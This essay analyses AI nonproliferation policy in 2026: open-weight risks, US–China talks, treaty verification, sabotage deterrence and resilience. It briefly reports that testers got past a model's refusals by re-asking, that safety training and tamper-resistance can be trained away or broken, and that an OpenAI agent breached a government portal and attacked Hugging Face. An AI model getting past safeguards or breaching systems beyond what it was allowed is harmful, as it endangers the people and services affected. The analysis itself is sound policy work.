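Since a developer can't add safeguards after publishing the weights, researchers have tried to build them in beforehand. The usual method, training the model to refuse harmful requests, works badly. Anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

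Developers can instead filter the training data. A developer that removes texts on dangerous biology, for example, gets a model that never learned much about the subject and so can reveal little about it. In experiments with fairly small models, this has left other abilities largely intact and made the missing knowledge much slower to restore by retraining. But a user can still give the model the missing papers. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A chatbot for accountants doesn't need virology, but hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming, so it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other.

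In tamper-resistant training, the developer instead repeatedly simulates someone retraining the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights to make that retraining less effective. Early versions withstood the attacks their designers had tried, but other researchers broke some of them by changing the details of the attack. Anthropic has also worked with the company AE Studio on modular training, which Amodei mentions as promising. Such methods generally aim to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public version.

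These methods can be useful even if attackers can break them. If restoring a dangerous ability is as hard as getting it some other way, publishing the weights adds little to the danger. A regulator could test this by giving a skilled team a budget and seeing how much of the ability it can restore. The result would need regular review, since cheaper chips and better techniques also help attackers.

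### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 made this technical question political. The Trump administration considered action against open-weight models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI soon joined, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory to decline.

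Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open weights on economic and security grounds. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure.

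Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He is more worried about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything. He also says a ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals from using them. Instead he wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part.

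Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their main factual disagreement is whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes how Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Mishcon de Reya adds that the commercial models available to the defenders restricted the hacking skills they needed, while OpenAI had loosened those restrictions on the models that attacked. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

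The answer probably differs between hacking and biology. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of finding it, though the Firefox attacks show that a fix can help attackers until users install it. Amodei points out that defending against a new virus could take years, even in the best case, while a capable model might help someone make one quickly from widely available materials. The security argument for open weights is therefore much weaker for a model that can help design a virus.

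Anthropic's testing proposal would restrict open-weight models more than its wording suggests. Alexander reports that the industry expects these models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and says Anthropic has not really explained what should happen then. A developer can still sell a closed model that fails a test by adding filters, but if an open-weight model fails and users can remove its safeguards, the developer can comply only by withholding the weights. The tests would therefore limit how capable an open-weight model could be until better safeguards exist. That may be the right policy for biological weapons, but its supporters should admit that it would hurt researchers and small companies.

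Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations propose a tiered system in which a developer must show more evidence of safety before opening up a more dangerous model. The developer might first offer the model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted laboratories, and publish them only if those laboratories found no serious danger. At present one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licence terms don't make such a release safe, since Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military work that the terms prohibited. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also favours tiers, partly because security testers need abilities that commercial developers refuse to provide. The group of vetted laboratories would have to be small and well guarded, because LLaMA's weights leaked online after Meta shared them with approved researchers.

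Alexander would rather wait, because he expects governments to restrict open-weight models after the first serious attack and thinks AI safety campaigners would waste their influence by demanding it sooner. He argues that criminals will probably cause small disasters before they can cause large ones, and that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. He recognises that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. His plan is also weak because a ban passed after an attack would stop the next release but leave the model used in the attack on thousands of computers.

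### Limiting a model that nobody can recall

A government that can't recall a model can still make it harder to use. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Compression reduces that number, but most people who want to use the largest open-weight models still rent computers or pay a company to run the model. The law could require these companies to verify their customers' identities, block dangerous requests, or refuse to run a particular model. It could also require sites such as Hugging Face to remove the file. These rules would restrict many casual users, but not someone with a saved copy and a suitable server.

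The hardware barrier doesn't last. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People can then run a smaller model with similar abilities themselves instead of relying on a host to run the original. Hosting rules can therefore work only for a while after a model's release, so a government that wants to use them has to have them ready beforehand.

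Courts can enforce penalties against companies that have offices and assets. They could perhaps hold a developer liable for an attack that its open-weight model made possible, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent. The prospect of a large judgment would make other developers more careful about publishing model weights, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

How much these limits achieve depends on how many people it takes to do the harm. Suppose 10,000 people would use a model for crime, and rules on hosting and hardware stop 95% of them. If the crime is fraud, the remaining 500 do perhaps a twentieth of the damage, and the rules are a great success. But 500 people with the means to try releasing a virus that could start a pandemic are still far too many.

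## Does restraint at home hand the lead to rivals abroad?

A country can enforce limits on its own AI developers, but not on those abroad. The argument against restraint is that if the United States slows its companies and China doesn't, China will take the lead. A dangerous model would still be built, perhaps a few months later, and it would belong to a government that Americans trust less.

Senior American officials think restraint at home would hand the lead to rivals abroad. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should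 involve humans, Bessent says*). In Congress, lobbyists seem to have stopped a push for regulation by arguing that America would lose its advantage under strict safety rules, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the greatest risk from AI is that China will come to dominate it. Amodei wants regulation but opposes a pause for a similar reason.

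Even people who want a worldwide halt accept much of this argument. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

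The objection is weaker against rules that take little time to follow. A law that made developers guard their weights against theft would help preserve the American lead by keeping China from stealing the models.

### What a leader can afford

A leading developer can use part of its lead for safety work. If it is six months ahead, it could test a model for two extra months and still release it four months before its rival. But if the rival never slows down, three such delays use up the lead. Chip export controls may lengthen the lead, which would give the leader more time for safety work.

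Amodei argues that slowing AI's improvement of itself from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. The claim is reasonable for the limit he describes, which rival governments would agree to, but it doesn't hold if only one side slows. Suppose self-improving AI lets China make four months of ordinary progress every month, while American law allows only two. A six-month American lead would then disappear in three months.

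China may also have reasons to slow down, since a system that escaped human control would threaten its government too. But China's leaders also worry about falling behind. Baker and colleagues note that the government has retreated from stricter safety proposals amid arguments that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Each government is therefore using the other's progress as a reason to regulate less.

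A government that controls access to a large market can also impose its rules on foreign sellers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in the EU, so a Chinese developer that wants European customers has the same duties as an American one. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' personal data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the model's weights. Control over a market also doesn't affect models that foreign governments train for their own use.

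### What China requires of its developers

China also regulates its AI developers. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before the public can use it, and its developer must register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. No American law requires anything similar. A 2024 Chinese standard lists 31 risks that companies should test for. To meet it, a chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000.

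Most of these risks concern content, such as subversion of the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and none concerns a model escaping control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover dangers that arise during training and internal use. China's rules therefore do little to limit dangerous capabilities. But China already approves models before release, and it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that process more easily than the United States could create such a process.

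So far, China has addressed these dangers mostly through guidance and promises. A framework that a national standards committee published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

Chinese leaders talk about the danger in public. In November 2026 Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Some Chinese scientists have been more specific. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Western researchers in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These statements were easy to make and don't show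 that China would accept a limit, but they make it harder to assume that China would refuse one whatever the danger.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's account of the talks added that the two countries could work together to prevent misuse of AI. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

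The warning channel could be useful, because accidents have already crossed borders. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. The United States has no federal law requiring such reports, and California's law may not have covered even the attack on Hugging Face. Washington could therefore warn Beijing only about incidents that companies chose to report or that it discovered itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would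 happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

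None of these announcements limits what either country may train or release. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

### How a mutual limit could be checked

Amodei ranks possible agreements by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreements to test models before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a broad slowdown or pause would be hardest.

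Agreements that governments would sign readily can be harder to check than ones most would reject. Governments might quickly sign a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but inspectors would struggle to find violations because a few chips can run a model. Few governments would accept a complete stop to AI development, but inspectors could confirm one by checking that the chips were off.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, studied how states could check rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Each country would report its large clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

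1. The reports are true.
2. The reported work follows the rules.
3. The reported clusters aren't doing unreported work as well.
4. The country has no hidden clusters.

A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would detect 90% of false reports but only 20% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat will build a hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think that each, once fully developed, could give meaningful evidence on all four points.

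A chip could keep a signed record of the code and data it ran, which would expose false claims about how a developer trained a model. Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the security features this requires, but researchers regularly find ways around such protections. They found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. Owners usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

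Separate devices called network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and trusted computers could compare it with the work the owner reported. Inspectors wouldn't have to trust the chips. However, the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign networking equipment, and taps can't read encrypted data unless the owner shares the key.

Power meters can show whether a data centre uses more electricity than its reported work needs, which may mean it is doing something else as well. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a training run on trusted computers and check the results against those reported. These methods are unfinished and imprecise, so a small violation could go undetected within the margin of error. Precise checks might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

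In a whistleblower programme, employees could compare their employer's reports with what they see at work and meet inspectors regularly in private. They might reveal any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Governments could start such programmes soon, but they work best when a violation needs many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, any of whom could have reported a violation.

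Inspectors could interview staff and look for stories that don't match. This needs no new technology and can catch people who never meant to reveal anything, but its value depends on how well the staff lie.

Governments already use spies, intercepted messages and hacking to gather intelligence, and these methods can uncover violations without the other country's permission. But an agency often can't reveal its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may have to take its word for it.

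The three layers that depend on people are the closest to ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in 2026 would therefore rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. If each had a 40% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would have a 78% chance of catching it. But a small, loyal team at a secret site might defeat all three at once, which would bring that chance much closer to 40%.

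### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Barnett's *The Closing Window* bases its plan on this treaty. The United States and China would lead a council that governs the treaty, and other countries could join.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

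Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the 10^24 limit, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. Someone who owned 16 could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without an inspector watching the chips.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods weaken any fixed limit on compute. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold. Monitored projects would have to use approved training methods, and inspectors would interview researchers. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people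 have the skills to do the restricted research, few enough to keep track of.

The treaty might have to last for decades. Its drafters concede that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. They accept all this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower, or who agrees with Amodei that developers learn to make AI safe by studying more capable models, has good reason to reject a ban this long. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, and would use verification to gain time to build defences.

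Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with small measures that build trust. The warning channel between Washington and Beijing could be one, if it begins to work.

### What the START inspectors could count

The best precedent for checking such a treaty is the series of Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The last, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles with an identification number for each, and reported when it moved them. Each side also monitored the other by satellite and could make up to 18 inspections a year.

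At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads under covers. The inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing how the warheads worked. Checks on AI would need an equivalent, such as a sealed computer that tests a model and shows inspectors only whether the model passed.

New START also shows that inspections last only as long as both sides want them. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

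AI would be harder to inspect than a missile base, which has an obvious purpose. A military data centre may hold chips used to plan operations and analyse intelligence, and Barnett expects that some governments won't let foreign inspectors near those chips. As with Iraq, a refusal wouldn't prove that a government had something to hide.

Software also leaves less physical evidence than a missile does. Removing a warhead takes cranes and a crew, while an operator can switch a chip from permitted inference to banned training in moments. A single visit tells an inspector little about how the chip will be used afterward, so AI requires continuous monitoring, whereas inspectors could verify compliance with START through occasional visits.

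Research is the hardest part to check, because a few people with modest computers might find a much better training method. Barnett adds that governments may be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want a restraint that doesn't depend on inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tries to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. They might first hack the training run and, if that fails, bomb the data centre. If every country expects this, none gains by trying. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large data centres are easy to attack.

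This approach could work between governments that don't trust each other enough to sign an agreement. But sabotage may only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An attack on an AI project would also fail if the developer had a copy of the weights elsewhere.

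Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. A country deciding whether to sabotage an AI project has to guess how close its rival is to a decisive advantage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. It may wait so long that the threat fails, or attack too early and start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the risk of escalation and recommend that governments agree in advance on which responses are acceptable, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see more of what they are doing.

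Those recommendations bring deterrence closer to a treaty, and Scher and colleagues' treaty relies partly on force. Its members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country building superintelligence, but could go on to disrupt the project by other means. The main difference is that the treaty's inspections would let a country show it was obeying the rules before anyone attacked it. Without inspections, its rivals would have to rely on intelligence alone, which can be badly wrong, as American intelligence about Iraq's weapons was in 2003.

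## If spread cannot be stopped, is slowing it worth the cost?

Export controls, treaties and threats of sabotage are meant to keep dangerous AI in few hands. They can't do so forever, because better methods keep making each capability cheaper to reproduce. Some researchers therefore want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, so that a capability does less harm once many people have it. Others think that no realistic amount of preparation would be enough for the most dangerous capabilities.

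### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. A criminal doesn't have to reorganise anything, so the paper's argument about misuse rests on the separate premise that AI often helps defenders more than attackers.

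Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model are limited. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords, so it must either refuse honest users or help thieves. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, such as email filters and browsers that block fake websites. They would concentrate defences against biological weapons on the sale of materials and equipment. These defences work whichever model the attacker used.

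They also think that restriction can weaken defence. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its programs before attackers find them, but only if it has access to a good model. Restriction would also leave many businesses relying on the same few models, so that one flaw could expose all of them, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. And because restriction depends on secrecy, a single leak would defeat it.

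Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their advice could backfire. Open-weight models and more competition would help society adapt to AI if it is an ordinary technology, but would make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend these measures with caution and a readiness to change course. That readiness is a weak safeguard for open weights, because a government that changes course can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

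The hacking abilities of Mythos challenged this position in April 2026. Anthropic limited access to the model to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as "differential access". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they expect real danger to schools, hospitals and power grids, and accept that limiting access might help for a short time. But they think it can delay the spread by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to control open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, which is a fair question, since Barnett's plan extends to interviewing researchers about their work.

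They don't oppose every limit. They consider chip export controls a modest measure, and say voluntary testing before release could give defenders time. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software. For years, fuzzers, programs that feed other programs unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, and defenders have made them a standard tool. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. This history supports the claim that software defences eventually catch up, but it is much weaker evidence about a field in which the first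 attack could kill millions.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but allows that the policy based on it may be right. If AI is unusually powerful, it is especially important not to slow defenders while attackers advance.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, also opposes long-term nonproliferation, but gives delay a larger role. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes monitoring the most advanced models from stopping a particular ability from spreading. The most advanced model at any given time needs an enormous data centre, so a government can find its developer. But once a model has an ability such as engineering smallpox, reproducing that ability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb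 needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. During that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help utilities improve their security. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability or by forecasting the capability sooner. Toner supports both, and says the usual lag before an equivalent open model appears is valuable. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to controls on spread, which become less feasible as more developers appear.

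The buffer for hacking has since shrunk to four or five months on AISI's short tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the agencies that it is too late to confine these hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The debate is not quite moot, though, because defenders can do a lot in four months if they have already planned the work.

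Toner doesn't promise her strategy will succeed, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape control, since people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### When defence might never catch up

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He doubts that a ban on nuclear physics would have kept the secret for long, because researchers would have worked out what the government was hiding. Confiscating all glass would have been hardly more realistic. The world avoided this situation only because nuclear bombs happen to need material that is hard to make.

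His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing crimes and at acting together. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

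Resilience fails in Bostrom's example because so few attackers are needed. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world has about 8,000 such people, and a programme that changed the minds of half of them would leave 4,000. Bostrom therefore considers extreme surveillance, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers monitor the feeds for preparations for mass murder. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system, though any government that had it could also use it to crush its opponents.

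The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also warns against basing policy on unlikely extremes. The lack of evidence for such a trend is a good reason not to build Bostrom's surveillance system now, but it is less reassuring about a sudden discovery, which would not show up in past data.

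Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, offer a more practical test. They generally prefer to block harm after someone has tried to misuse a model, because by then defenders know more about what that person is doing. They would restrict the capability itself when later defences are too weak, the harm is large, and the restriction can mostly spare honest users. To compare the effects, they multiply two ratios:

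(harm from misuse ÷ value of honest use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of honest use lost)

A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm. Suppose a model's biology skills are worth 100 to honest users and cause an expected harm of 20. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuse and 3% of the honest use prevents 18 in harm and loses 3 in benefit, so the result is 18/3, or 6. If the same values apply to writing persuasive emails, but the filter can block only half of the misuse and also blocks a quarter of the honest use, it prevents 10 in harm and loses 25 in benefit, so the result is 10/25, or 0.4. Narayanan and Kapoor's email example is therefore a good argument against restricting email writing, but it doesn't settle the question for biology.

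Anderljung and Hazell use poison as an example of a threat against which later defences are weak. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, running on an old laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 molecules, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest keeping such programs on their developers' servers, with filters and an approval process for legitimate research. But the researchers had used public data and software, so these restrictions would mainly stop less skilled people. Anderljung and Hazell think that screening orders for chemicals is probably more important. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar screening, so the two pairs disagree mostly about what to do if it isn't enough.

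### Patching software and protecting people

Software is the better case for resilience, but defenders still need time. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that by 22 May 2026 the companies in Project Glasswing had found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software and more than ten thousand flaws in total. Anthropic has not released the raw data behind these figures. The main difficulty now comes after a flaw is found. People have to confirm that it is real, the software's maintainers have to write a fix, and users have to install it. More access to AI will do little for a water company that has nobody to install the fixes. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends federal money, tools and expertise for water systems, electric utilities and nonprofits that repair important software.

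Biological defence is slower. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast, yet about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first major approvals, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Governments can also prepare without knowing the virus in advance, by stockpiling masks, improving ventilation, and making companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers are ordering. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker also needs equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't simply provide. Zvi noted in *AI #196* that by late November 2026 the United States had a national policy on screening orders for DNA and similar molecules. Such a policy protects people only if suppliers, including those abroad, follow it.

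### What three months of delay can buy

The value of delay depends on how long defenders need to prepare. Suppose they start when a developer first builds a model with a dangerous capability, and the capability spreads widely four months later. If they need ten months, people are exposed for six. A policy that delays the spread by another three months halves that exposure.

| Time defenders need | Exposure if the capability spreads in 4 months | Exposure if it spreads in 7 months | Reduction |
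|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | None | None | None |
| **10 months** | 6 months | 3 months | 50% |
| **5 years** | 56 months | 53 months | 5% |

When defenders need five years, the same delay leaves nearly all of the danger in place. But it still removes three months of exposure, just as it does when they need ten. If each month of exposure carries a 1% chance of an attack that kills a million people, the delay reduces expected deaths by 30,000 in both cases. Delay can therefore be worthwhile against a biological threat even though it can't solve the problem.

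Better forecasting can produce the same gain without holding anything back. If defenders start three months before the model exists, they finish seven months after it appears instead of ten, and exposure again falls from six months to three.

A delay is less useful if it also keeps the model from defenders. Suppose a law gains the three extra months by denying everyone the model for its first three months. If defenders can do nothing without the model, they finish in month 13 while the capability spreads in month 7, so people are exposed for six months, the same as without the law. If defenders can work at half speed without it, they finish after 11.5 months and exposure is 4.5 months. Exposure falls to three months only if defenders have the model from the start.

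Limited access, as in Project Glasswing, is meant to achieve that result, but it helps only the defenders on the list. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that the best systems for defence are either unreleased or restricted to pre-approved organisations, and argues that governments should build cyber defence on open models. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model during the July attack. A longer list would reach more hospitals and small companies, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10% with ten organisations and 63% with a hundred.

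### The costs of restriction

Restricting access to AI models can concentrate power in the companies that keep access. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the limits on Mythos excessive and probably harmful to security in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor add that outside researchers can't study a model's safety properly if only its developer has full access. These arguments don't rest on measurements, and the rules on frontier AI are too new for much to be known about how they affect competition.

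Privacy law provides some evidence on how rules affect smaller firms. After the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018, the economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Both changes faded by the end of the year. The study supports the worry that rules can favour big companies. However, the privacy law applied to firms of almost every size, while the main duties in the American AI laws fall on the largest developers.

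The state can also gain too much power. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of control over an AI company. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, warns that approval under unclear standards might depend as much on a company's relations with officials as on the safety of its model. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, and the FRONTIER Act would at least let a company demand a hearing.

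According to the same article, rules on release can miss dangers from models used inside a company. Requiring strict approval before release could make this worse if a developer responded by using its strongest models internally for longer. The remedy is to apply the rules to internal use as well. It is harder to stop restricted activity from moving to people who ignore the law, as the trade in smuggled chips shows.

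Delay also postpones benefits. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, replies that a slowdown would hold back only stronger models, and that people have barely begun to use the ones they have. That is true of most office work, but a stronger model might find a treatment that today's models can't. If that treatment would save 120,000 lives a year, a two-month delay could lead to 20,000 deaths. To be justified, the delay by itself would have to prevent at least as many expected deaths, for instance by reducing by one percentage point the chance of a pandemic that would kill two million people. Neither side can estimate these figures well, which favours short delays tied to a specific danger over long general ones.

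### Who gains from the calls for regulation

Critics of the 2026 calls for regulation suspect that the companies want to protect their own position, and Anthropic was ahead of most rivals when it asked for limits. Trump dismissed Amodei's September appeal as part of a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. A more specific accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour. The head of the FTC raised this concern when he warned of companies digging moats.

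The blogger Zvi, who supports regulation, complains in *AI #189* that opponents mostly attack the people and groups who work on AI safety instead of answering them. A motive doesn't show that a proposal is bad, but it is a good reason to look at whom the proposal would bind. Zvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers, so Anthropic would bear costs that a startup would not. Tighter controls on chips and distillation would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the suspicion of self-interest is stronger for those controls than for the audits.

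Some defenders of open-weight models fear that a regulator could later change the FRONTIER Act's thresholds to cover those models. Under the bill as introduced, only Congress could change the thresholds. Zvi replies more broadly that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right that these goals conflict, though critics may reasonably prefer to accept more risk.

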